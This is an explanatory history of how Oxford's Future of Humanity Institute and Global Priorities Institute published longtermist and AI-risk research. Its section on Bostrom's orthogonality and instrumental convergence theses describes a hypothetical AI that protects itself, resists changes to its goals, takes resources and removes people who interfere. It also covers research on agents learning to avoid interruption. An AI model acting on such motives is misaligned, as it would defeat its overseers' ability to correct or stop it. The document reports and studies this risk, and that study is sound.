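# How Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Global Priorities Institute took AI risk into academic journals

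## The two institutes and their reasons for writing for academics

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) were research centres in the Faculty of Philosophy at the University of Oxford. FHI existed from 2005 to 2024 and GPI from 2018 to 2025. Researchers at both argued that the very long-run future deserves far more attention than it gets, and that advanced artificial intelligence could ruin it. In 2018 the two institutes were across a hall from each other, and they came to share a main funder. They differed over how much it mattered to publish these arguments in academic journals.

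Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded FHI as a three-year project and recruited from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) is an insider's history, which he warns is neither unbiased nor complete. The benefactor James Martin gave the first money. Up to 2016, the Oxford school named after him supplied about 60% of FHI's funds, and the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied about 20% each. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, later became the most important funder, giving £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018.

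GPI's founding director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who had moved from the philosophy of physics to ethics. According to *Hilary Greaves' home page*, she was director from 2017 to 2022, so her term began a little before the institute formally opened. The first researchers were philosophers. Economists joined them later, and GPI eventually added psychology. Open Philanthropy paid for much of this. Its first grant, described in *Global Priorities Institute — General Support*, was £2.41m over five years for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. The six grants to GPI in Open Philanthropy's database total about $17.6m. After its first full academic year, GPI reported that other private donors had given £3m by the end of 2019.

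### The basic terms

Both institutes had close ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can, using evidence and argument to work out how. *Global priorities research* is academic work on how to do the most good with limited resources. It covers very abstract questions, such as how to choose when unsure which moral theory is right, and fairly practical ones, such as whether a philanthropist should spend now or invest and spend later.

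*Longtermism* is the view that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority. In its research agenda, the Global Priorities Institute assumed that all the effects of an action count, however indirect, and that they count equally wherever and whenever they occur. On these assumptions, if humanity could last for a very long time, most of what is at stake in some choices today may lie centuries or millennia away. *Strong longtermism* is the bolder claim that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions today.

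An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. That potential could be lost even if people survived, for instance under a permanent tyranny. The concern about AI is largely about *AI alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. A very capable system with other aims might permanently take control from humans.

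### From draft to print

An academic paper takes about a year to get from first idea to submission, even in philosophy, where nobody has to run experiments. Greaves gave this estimate in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). She said it takes a few months to turn a vague idea into a possible research programme, and a few more to decide what belongs in the paper.

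At this point a GPI author could post the draft as a *working paper*, a complete paper that an institute posts in its own series before or instead of journal publication. GPI began its series in September 2019 with 13 papers, and *All GPI working papers* lists drafts by outside scholars as well as staff. A *preprint* serves a similar purpose, but the author, rather than an institute, posts it on a public server such as arXiv before peer review.

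The author then submits the paper, normally to one journal at a time. Journals and conferences use *peer review*, in which they ask experts to assess a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. A journal's editor can reject a paper without consulting anyone. If the paper looks promising, the editor sends it to referees, often two, who usually stay anonymous and recommend rejection, revision or acceptance. When the outcome is good, it is usually a request for revision. The author then rewrites the paper, answers the referees point by point and resubmits it, sometimes more than once. If the journal rejects the paper, the author starts again at another. An accepted paper is called "forthcoming" and may wait months more to appear in an issue.

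A paper by Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, gives an idea of how long publication could take. It treats a person torn between moral theories as if the theories were parties bargaining over what to do. GPI had released it as a working paper by 2019. Greaves still listed it as forthcoming in May 2023, and the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* published it that year. Some papers remain working papers. Andreas Mogensen's *Staking Our Future*, a 2019 critique of one step in the case for longtermism, was still listed as one in GPI's publications when the institute closed. That doesn't mean a journal rejected it, since an author may never submit a paper or may fold its argument into another.

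A *forum post* is an article on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum that is open to votes and comments and appears without first being assessed by a referee. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI, the Alignment Forum specialises in AI alignment, and the EA Forum serves effective altruists. A post can draw objections within hours, and they may well be better than a referee's. But the author can ignore them and leave the text unchanged, whereas a referee's objection can hold up a paper until the author deals with it. GPI used both journals and forum posts, and put its annual reports on the EA Forum.

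### GPI's routes to impact

Academic journals were a slow channel for people in a hurry to improve the world, but the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) explained in its research agenda why academic work was needed. It held as a "core belief" that setting priorities by effectiveness on any large scale first required a wide base of high-quality research and more attention from academics. On this view, ideas had to be established in journals before they could gain wider influence.

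In a guide for applicants to its fellowship, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) distinguished two ways a paper can do good. It can reach practical decision-makers directly, or it can inspire other academics to take up an important question. GPI wrote that prestige and academic uptake are critical to the second route but in themselves irrelevant to the first.

Philip Trammell's working paper on the timing of philanthropy, which GPI posted in 2021, shows why the distinction matters. In his model, patient funders invest everything and spend nothing for long stretches. A foundation could read the draft and change its spending plans without caring where, or whether, it was published. The journal would matter a lot if the aim was for other economists to build on the model, because academics use a journal's name to decide what to read and cite, and hiring committees use it to decide whom to employ.

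GPI asked applicants to consider the two kinds of impact separately, though it acknowledged that they tend to go together. It is hard to write a paper that inspires academics without also advancing an important line of thought. The possible exceptions were survey articles, encyclopedia entries and programmatic papers, whose main purpose is to draw scholars in.

The guide also separated research by its intended audience. Some research informs people who are already trying to do as much good as they can, and some aims to increase their number. In a sister version for its early-career programme, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) labelled these aims "Prioritisation" and "Advocacy". GPI focused mainly on prioritisation. It reasoned that a rigorous body of work for the committed also persuades outsiders, by showing that the enterprise is sensible, whereas an essay on why people should try to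 do good offers little to someone who already does. It still did a limited amount of research purely for the uncommitted.

Working through academia was different from advocacy. GPI wanted other academics to work on the priorities themselves, whereas a paper might win converts as easily through a newspaper as through a journal.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) told applicants that even an impressive paper would not normally be a high priority if it merely added to an existing literature. On an earlier home page, GPI said it preferred projects that ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce. This was awkward, since the institute wanted journals to accept work on questions it had chosen partly because academics were neglecting them.

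### Ideas that spread from universities

Michelle Hutchinson, who ran operations while GPI was getting started, described the larger hope in another 80,000 Hours interview, *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017). The hope was that academics would test and sharpen the ideas of effective altruism, which would then spread into society. She pointed out that journalists and policymakers consult academics as experts, and that academics teach the people who go on to run the country.

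Hutchinson's favourite precedent was neoliberalism, the free-market school of economic thought. It had a poor reputation in the 1940s and 1950s but was dominant by the 1970s, which she attributed at least partly to its supporters' work to build it up inside universities. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, added that the comparison implied no approval of the doctrine. The precedent is weak evidence because it is a single case, picked because it succeeded, and the economic troubles of the 1970s did a good deal to discredit the rival view. It hardly supports a claim stronger than Hutchinson's "at least partly".

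She also gave cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology as cautionary examples. Both won press attention in the 1970s and then failed to grow much. She thought one reason was that enthusiasts had dismissed the cryobiologists and chemists in neighbouring fields, who resented seeing publicity run ahead of the science and tried to shut the enthusiasts out. Effective altruists, with quick answers and a lot of attention, could easily annoy people who had spent decades on similar problems, and academic work was partly a way to guard against that.

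Greaves told Wiblin and Harris that lecturers design courses around whatever decent academic literature exists. There was little on the questions effective altruists cared about, so students came across those ideas on websites, in student societies or in the pub, if at all, and many of those who did were unconvinced. A proper literature could get the ideas onto the syllabus, and she expected a more rigorous treatment to persuade more people, including future world leaders. Academics could also influence governments more directly, since governments ask leading academics for advice. She thought this worked better for economists than for philosophers, which was one reason GPI was keen to hire economists, but it found them harder to recruit, perhaps because of the pressure on them to publish and the narrow range of work their journals would accept.

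Greaves said that GPI's researchers wrote some papers to set out properly what effective altruists already believed. They wrote others because they were radically unsure of the answer to a question and wanted to find out. The institute also avoided using the name "effective altruism" with academics, partly because it put some of them off.

Setting up inside a university was expensive. Hutchinson told Wiblin and colleagues that Oxford required funding for a whole contract before it would hire anyone, and that a permanent post needed an endowment of around £5m. But some very good researchers would only join an institute inside a university, because leaving academia even briefly could prevent them from becoming professors later. They also needed to publish in top journals, which might not accept work on GPI's topics. In 2017, GPI therefore planned to ask researchers to spend half their time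 on a shared agenda and the other half on any work that sustained their academic careers, even if it was unrelated to the agenda.

### Measuring progress over fifty years

In its 2020–21 report, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) wrote that it had a reasonably clear idea of what it wanted to have helped achieve in about fifty years, but it did not describe this in the report. Greaves had come closest to doing so in 2018, when Wiblin asked her to look 10 to 30 years ahead. She described a future with many more journal articles on questions that bear on large decisions, a larger share of academic effort devoted to those questions, and a place for them in undergraduate and graduate courses. GPI's nearer-term goals in the report fit that description. It planned to publish relevant papers in prestigious journals and encourage others to work on relevant topics.

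GPI had no agreed way to measure either goal. In 2017 Hutchinson expected to rely mainly on the number of articles in top journals, because philosophers and economists largely agree on which journals those are. She also wanted to track how many scholars wrote papers in response, and said GPI would have to rethink its strategy if nobody was reading its work. Four years later the institute was still using what it called crude indicators, such as the number of papers published, which ignored both their quality and their importance to its mission. That year it produced seven working papers, had seven papers under review at top journals and had two accepted. A project to design better measures began in 2021 but stalled when the research manager resigned.

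Judging research by the number of publications could also favour the wrong work. In the same report, GPI worried that its research might become too "ivory-tower", addressing the concerns of mainstream academia over those of people deciding where to give money or which career to choose. Its remedy was more direct contact between its researchers and those people, and plain summaries of its main papers.

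### FHI's ethos

Greaves told Wiblin and Harris that donors should give to FHI if they thought the big picture was already clear and only wanted to know which risks were largest and how to reduce them. FHI's researchers, she said, were "not really trying to place research articles in academically prestigious journals". They used whatever methods they needed, however messy, to work out what to do, and then went straight to governments and companies. She called this a division of labour and thought both kinds of work were extremely valuable.

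Sandberg, who spent many years at FHI, describes its ethos in similar terms. The job was to find neglected topics that deserved recognition, show that they mattered, invent tools to start work on them and then, with luck, hand them on as they matured. He writes that this "obviously did not optimize for standard academic reward", but favoured building new fields and advocacy aimed at whoever needed to hear it, whether the public, policymakers, entrepreneurs or a particular group of researchers. From 2016, FHI's website listed three tests for a research question: it had to be critically important for humanity's future, it had to be unduly neglected, and the researchers needed some idea of how to make progress on it.

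The ethics of human enhancement was a major focus in FHI's first years. In 2010 it still attracted plenty of academic and public interest, so more papers would have been easy to publish. But FHI mostly moved on, because the field's likely impact over the coming years looked small compared with that of global catastrophes and AI.

Greaves's description fits the FHI of 2018 better than the early FHI, which produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007 and had 32 more in preparation, while still a very small group. Sandberg attributes this partly to necessity. Money was short, and members felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers, sometimes on less relevant topics, to pay the bills and fit in with the university. He reprints a LessWrong comment in which FHI complained that without enough private money it had to chase academic funding and do some less relevant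 work in return. Sandberg says Open Philanthropy's large grants, which came without such conditions, let the institute expand its research wherever its staff thought they could make the most difference.

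## The Future of Humanity Institute: existential risk and superintelligence in print

Nick Bostrom had published two of the papers behind FHI's agenda before the institute existed. *Existential Risks* appeared in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a small online journal first called the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Transhumanists hope to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on FHI's rise and fall (Ough, 2025). His paper defined existential risk much as FHI later used the term, and listed badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes. According to Sandberg, it also introduced differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. The paper became a founding text of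 the field even though the journal had little prestige.

*Astronomical Waste* followed in 2003 in *Utilitas*, an established philosophy journal devoted to utilitarianism. Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who counts all future happiness should care far more about settling space safely than about settling it soon. By that measure, every century of delay wastes starlight that could have supported an enormous number of lives, but the resources will last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would use up only 1% of a billion-year future, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth at least that much delay.

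### The arithmetic of a tiny reduction in risk

In 2013 Bostrom published the argument in *Global Policy*, a journal for policymakers as well as academics. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* contains a calculation that supporters and critics of longtermism still quote. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there could be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) lives of about 100 years each. Bostrom considered this figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

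The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, has an expected gain of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives. That reduction is far too small for anyone to detect, but it would be worth as much as saving 100 million people.

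The multiplication is correct, but the result depends heavily on its inputs. Someone who thinks there is no moral loss when a possible person never comes to exist would exclude nearly all of the 10¹⁶ lives. The figure also depends on humanity being fairly safe once it gets past the danger in question. If a 10% risk of extinction recurred every century, humanity could expect to last only about ten more centuries. At a billion lives per century, that is 10¹⁰ lives, and the same reduction in risk would be worth about 100 lives instead of 100 million.

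Bostrom himself had written about the problem with multiplying huge stakes by tiny probabilities. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a short 2009 paper in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, a man hands his wallet to an unarmed mugger who promises a reward so large that even a minuscule chance of getting it makes the trade look good. The 2013 calculation also doesn't show that any particular grant or policy lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸, or even that it doesn't raise it.

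FHI researchers also made some progress on estimating the risk of human extinction from natural hazards. In *Scientific Reports* in 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall reasoned from the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. If natural hazards had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the odds of surviving that long would be below one in a million, so the true annual risk is almost certainly lower. Such evidence can mislead because only survivors can collect it, a problem that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had tackled in *Nature* in 2005.

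No comparable record exists for engineered pathogens or advanced AI. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), written for general readers, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with AI the largest single contributor at about 1 in 10. These numbers are Ord's own judgements. He and his colleagues had used data to bound the natural risk, but nobody could derive these numbers that way.

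In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), Bostrom suggested that at some level of technology a civilisation almost certainly comes to ruin unless it can coordinate globally. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that destroys whoever discovers it, but the urn may contain one. He considered remedies including intrusive surveillance and much stronger global governance, and the paper provoked a wide debate.

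### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) offered an explanation of why a very capable AI would be dangerous. It appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a journal on AI and philosophy, and Bostrom thanked three anonymous referees in a note. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His *orthogonality thesis* is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it could have. A superintelligent system might, for example, have no final goal except calculating the decimals of pi.

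Bostrom had an answer to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is morally right and act on it. Even if moral facts exist and move anyone who fully understands them, a system could plan very well while lacking whatever faculty it takes to understand them. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, for instance at moving his dental appointments to Tuesdays. This defence relies on a narrow definition of intelligence, and it leaves open whether skill at planning and moral understanding would tend to develop together in the systems people actually build.

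The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that agents with very different final goals will have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. An agent whose goal lies in the future is more likely to achieve it if the agent still exists then, so it has a reason to protect itself. It is also more likely to succeed if it still has the same goal, so it has a reason to resist changes to that goal. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources help with almost any goal, so it has reasons to seek those too. Bostrom credited the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro with pioneering papers on the idea.

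A system with a modest goal may still be unsafe. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as doing so didn't interfere with anything else it valued. Together the two theses suggest that a system with a harmless-sounding goal might have reasons to take resources that people need and to remove people who could interfere. It might cooperate only as long as cooperation served its goal.

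These arguments are far from a forecast. Orthogonality concerns which minds are possible and leaves open what goals a real training process will produce. Bostrom thought it was probably easier to build a system with a simple goal than one with human values, but he did not demonstrate this. He also listed exceptions to convergence. An agent might change its own goals to win others' trust, or, if its technology was poor, find extra resources not worth the effort of acquiring them. Equally powerful rivals would further complicate the analysis. He gave no date for superintelligence and no probability of disaster, and he did not show that a system with these motives would achieve its goals.

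Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, doubted that advanced AI had to be a goal-seeking agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that a large collection of specialised AI services could deliver most of the benefits with less of the risk. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute later told Ough that AI seemed to be heading towards many systems instead of one that takes over the world, though he allowed that this could change. Having many systems would not by itself remove the risk, since each of them could have the reasons that Bostrom described.

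Most readers learned of these ideas from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 bestseller. Sandberg writes that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, so some specialists had seen the book's argument before the *Minds and Machines* paper came out.

### Papers, reports and conferences

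By Sandberg's count, three salaried researchers and the director produced FHI's 40 early journal papers. If those four wrote them all, each finished one about every two months. FHI also lists 43 other articles and book chapters and five books from the same period. In November 2006, it helped start the blog Overcoming Bias.

An EU-funded project on human enhancement helped fund FHI from 2006 to 2008. The project required agreed outputs, which FHI delivered while trying to keep some time for the questions it cared about more. The pressure to look academically legible also affected hiring. Sandberg says academics from outside FHI sat on the appointment panels, so some recruits needed a record those outsiders could understand.

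FHI also had its own series of technical reports. Its *Archived Papers* describes them as work too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interest for a journal. Some reached journals anyway. *Racing to the Precipice*, which models how competing AI teams may skimp on safety to win, was a report in 2013 and a paper in *AI & Society* in 2016. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* remained a report.

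Philosophy journals were not much use for persuading AI researchers, many of whom doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. Sandberg says FHI members began to publish regularly at AI conferences because of this scepticism, as well as out of genuine interest. Computer scientists treat their leading conferences much as other fields treat journals, and having a paper accepted counts towards a researcher's career.

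A good example is *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI presented at one such conference in 2016. If an operator keeps stopping a system that learns by trial and error, the system may learn to avoid the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong defined mathematically the conditions under which interruptions would not distort the system's learning. They showed that Q-learning, a standard method, already meets them and that Sarsa, another standard method, does so after a small change. An AI researcher could check this result without holding any opinion about superintelligence.

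In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues, including FHI researchers, surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences about their expectations for AI. They posted a preprint in May 2017, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2018. Taken together, the 352 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. The median respondent put a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

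These forecasts are now out of date. Sandberg says that follow-up surveys in 2022 and 2023 found shorter and shorter timelines, but nearly all of the change came between those two surveys. The 50% date was still about 2060 in 2022, then fell to 2047 a year later. He also notes that the experts disagreed widely and that there is good reason to doubt such forecasts, even when averaged.

### Access to parliaments and the UN

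Sandberg names eight FHI researchers who accepted invitations to present to the UK Parliament, including Bostrom, Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Allan Dafoe, who led the work on AI governance. Dafoe also spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Sandberg writes that the UN invited Bostrom to address its General Assembly in 2015, but Ough describes it as a briefing to a UN committee. Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office and contributed to the UN's 2020 Human Development Report. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted *The Precipice* at the General Assembly in 2021.

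Journals may have had little to do with much of this. Some evidence comes from the Research Excellence Framework, a national exercise that grades university research and helps determine public funding. In the 2021 round, the University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study of FHI's influence, led with *Superintelligence*, which had sold more than 250,000 copies. It listed six works as the underlying research: the book, a chapter, two conference papers, a report and only one journal article. Oxford even credited the book with developing the orthogonality thesis, which had appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* two years earlier.

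The case study also cited Cotton-Barratt's testimony to a House of Commons committee in March 2016 and Bostrom's to a House of Lords committee in October 2017, both after *Superintelligence* came out. The Commons committee later recommended a standing commission on AI, and the Lords committee recommended more funding for PhD places. But committees hear many witnesses, and Oxford had an interest in claiming as much influence as it could.

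FHI had some access to government and business before either book. For the 2014 round, the University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* listed advice that Bostrom gave in 2010 and 2011 to a US State Department forum, a World Economic Forum council and the reinsurer Amlin. It cited where his research was published as proof that it was good, on the grounds that such journals and publishers only print work of international quality. This is a weak argument about any particular paper, though it shows that journals could help FHI by letting people accept its work without judging it themselves. But the submission also highlighted a BBC article on existential risk that drew 1.2 million readers in a day.

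The best evidence for the influence of a single paper comes from a funder, Open Philanthropy. It told the University of Oxford that Bostrom's work on astronomical waste was an important factor in its early interest in the long-run future. By 2020, half of its funding went to that area. Its chief executive also named *Superintelligence* as one reason he came to worry about AI. But a grantmaker could have found the argument of *Astronomical Waste* convincing regardless of its publication in *Utilitas*.

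The effect of the Oxford name is hard to isolate because FHI had it throughout its existence. The governance team left Oxford in 2021 and, by Sandberg's account, did very well as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, but it had already made its reputation at Oxford. The books and the university's name probably did more than the journals to get FHI invited.

People who knew the research disagree about its quality. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that much of it was poor and possibly harmful. She objected to treating existential risks such as AI and pandemics separately, when the same institutions and incentives may drive them all. Baum thought that FHI had backed up its prominence with significant research, unlike some famous commentators on humanity's future.

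### The closure

FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, but its standing in its own faculty was poor. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas at FHI "the currency was cool ideas that could improve the world". This difference grew as FHI attracted money with fewer conditions, and its researchers felt less pressure to publish in the traditional way.

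In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and a large part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant went unspent. The governance team, by then FHI's largest, left the following year to escape the faculty's restrictions. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. His resignation letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but faulted him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

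In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, along with an apology, after learning that a critic was about to publish it. The email contained a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him and investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew FHI's remaining staff contracts, and Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

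In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. But he admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics, seriously misjudged how people would react to some of its messages and managed its growth badly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member whom Ough quotes, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

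Oxford has said very little about the closure. It told Ough that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. A spokesperson told the student newspaper *Cherwell*, for its article *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, that the decision was difficult and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. The phrase in the headline comes from Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who considers FHI's ideology noxious. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

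The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* speculates that the disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent backer of effective altruism, affected Oxford's attitude. His business collapsed in late 2022 and the email became public in 2023, so neither scandal can explain a freeze that began in 2020. Both may have made FHI harder to rescue. Hostility to the subject does not fully explain the freeze either, since the same faculty still housed GPI when FHI closed.

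## The Global Priorities Institute: longtermism and AI risk in philosophy and economics

Greaves and MacAskill made GPI's best-known argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, helped found effective altruism. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists the paper among the canonical defences of longtermism. It appeared in print about six years after the working paper, in a book rather than a journal.

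### The case for strong longtermism

GPI posted the first version on 24 September 2019. The next day, Pablo (2019) shared it and seven other papers in a forum post, *A bunch of new GPI papers*. A reader asked which had been peer reviewed, and Pablo answered that there seemed to be no quick way to tell without searching for each one.

In that version, Greaves and MacAskill claimed that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is among the fairly small set with the best expected effects on the very long run. They defined the very long run as starting 100 or even 1,000 years from now, and treated earlier effects as "little more than" tie-breakers. Their main example was Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to do as much good as possible with it. They assumed that 10¹⁵ people are still to come, in expectation, and supposed that $1 billion could cut the chance of an existential catastrophe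 from AI by 0.001 percentage points. Shivani's $10,000 would then save 100,000 lives in expectation, compared with about three if she bought malaria nets. They suggested OpenAI as one possible recipient, though many people who worry about AI would now consider donating to it a bad idea.

In the revised version, *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill narrowed the thesis to the most important decisions people face today, which they took to be how to spend money that can go to any cause and which career to choose. They argued that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and that most of its benefit comes in the far future. They dropped the remark about tie-breakers and made clear that they did not think near-future benefits were small in absolute terms.

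The argument depends on the ratio of the good achievable in the far future to the most good achievable in the near future. If the most good anyone can do in the near future is 1 unit, and some option does 100 units of good in the far future and no harm before then, the best option overall must be worth at least 100. Any option worth at least 90 can get no more than 1 unit from the near future, so at least 89 must come from the far future. Greaves and MacAskill therefore only needed to show that the ratio is large.

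They used malaria nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100, as the benchmark for the near future. For the far future, they used three estimates of how many people are still to come. The highest, 10²⁴, allows for space settlement and conscious AI, and the lowest, 10¹⁴, is based on humanity staying on Earth for about a million years. The table gives their results in lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100.

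| Use of the money | 10²⁴ people | 10¹⁸ people | 10¹⁴ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing health systems for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets (near-future benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate, only AI safety beats the nets, and it has the weakest evidence of the three. Greaves and MacAskill admitted that there was no hard quantitative evidence. They assumed a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe within a century, well below the 1–10% they attributed to experts, and judged that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. The second figure is essentially a guess, but it could be far too high without changing the result, since the nets come out ahead only if $1 billion cuts the risk by less than 1 in 400 million. That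 margin doesn't help if the money is no more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it, but Greaves and MacAskill considered it too pessimistic to insist on this.

AI also widened the argument's appeal. People who see no moral loss when a possible person never exists have much less reason to look for asteroids that could wipe out humanity. But an AI that seized power, or a dictator who used AI to rule forever, might leave an enormous population alive, and under most moral theories it matters whether those people's lives go well or badly.

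### Cluelessness, fanaticism and duty

The 2021 version has new sections on two objections. One is that we are clueless about the far future. Greaves and MacAskill imagined people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help distant generations. These people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, because the benefits of science would never have occurred to them. We may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill replied that whether a decision is rational depends on what the person knows at the time, and that people can assign some probability to possibilities they haven't thought of. This is a reasonable defence of the method, though it gives little reason to trust the numbers.

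The other objection is fanaticism, which Bostrom had raised in *Pascal's Mugging*. As Thornley explains in *Summary*, GPI's short guide to the paper, it can seem fanatical to spend $1 billion on a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe when the same money would almost certainly help many people now. Greaves and MacAskill replied tentatively that always refusing such gambles also has implausible consequences, and that these probabilities may not be small enough to raise the problem.

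They also argued that people *ought* to choose the options that are best for the far future, because we should take an action if it does far more good than the alternatives, requires comparatively little sacrifice from us and breaks no serious moral rule. Andreas Mogensen, a colleague at GPI, objected to an early form of this argument in *Staking Our Future*, which GPI posted within two days of the original paper. He argued that high stakes do not always override other moral considerations. What we do now also affects who will be born, so people living in a bad future might owe their existence to our choices and could not complain that we had made them worse off.

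In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), Greaves and Tarsney examined how far the argument for longtermism reaches, noting that the standard case concerns a small set of risks and a small set of choices. Greaves and MacAskill had written in 2021 that they were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

The paper finally appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a 608-page open-access book edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, with contributions from supporters and critics of longtermism. By late 2021, Oxford University Press had accepted the proposal and GPI had commitments for 33 chapters. The book has 30, plus an introduction. Some contributors expected it much sooner. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) asked readers to cite their chapter, *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, as a 2023 publication.

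The volume went through peer review, but Greaves was one of its editors, so the paper's inclusion is weaker evidence of independent approval than acceptance by a journal would have been. Some of the paper's critics responded to it in journals before it was formally published. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, for example, took the 2019 working paper as its starting point and came out in *Synthese* in 2023.

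### How long publication took

GPI's report on 2020–21 lists eight working papers in an appendix. The table gives the venue GPI listed for each when it closed in 2025. The closing list still calls the book chapter a working paper, so that entry comes from the earlier report.

| Paper | Working paper | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mogensen and Thorstad, *Tough Enough?* | 2020 | *Synthese*, 2022 |
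| Thomas, *Simulation Expectation* | 2021 | *Erkenntnis*, 2024 |
| Barrett and Schmidt, *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* | 2021 | *Philosophers' Imprint*, 2024 |
| Thorstad, *The Scope of Longtermism* | 2021 | Forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* |
| Trammell, *Dynamic Public Good Provision* | 2021 | Working paper |
| Thomas, *Doomsday and Objective Chance* | 2021 | Working paper |
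| Mogensen, *Do Not Go Gentle* | 2021 | Working paper |
| John and MacAskill, *Longtermist Institutional Reform* | 2020 | Chapter in *The Long View* |

The three papers that reached journals took two or three years, and a fourth was still waiting for publication after about four. GPI did not make this comparison itself, and eight papers from a single year are too few to show how long a typical GPI paper took. They also can't show why three remained working papers.

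### Thorstad's case against astronomical value

GPI also employed David Thorstad, one of longtermism's most persistent critics, who joined as a postdoctoral researcher in autumn 2020 and later co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*. In *The Scope of Longtermism*, he argued that options with overwhelming far-future benefits are rare, so longtermism applies to fewer decisions than its supporters tend to think. Another of his papers, *High Risk, Low Reward*, appeared in 2023 in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy. PhilPapers includes it among the key objections to longtermism.

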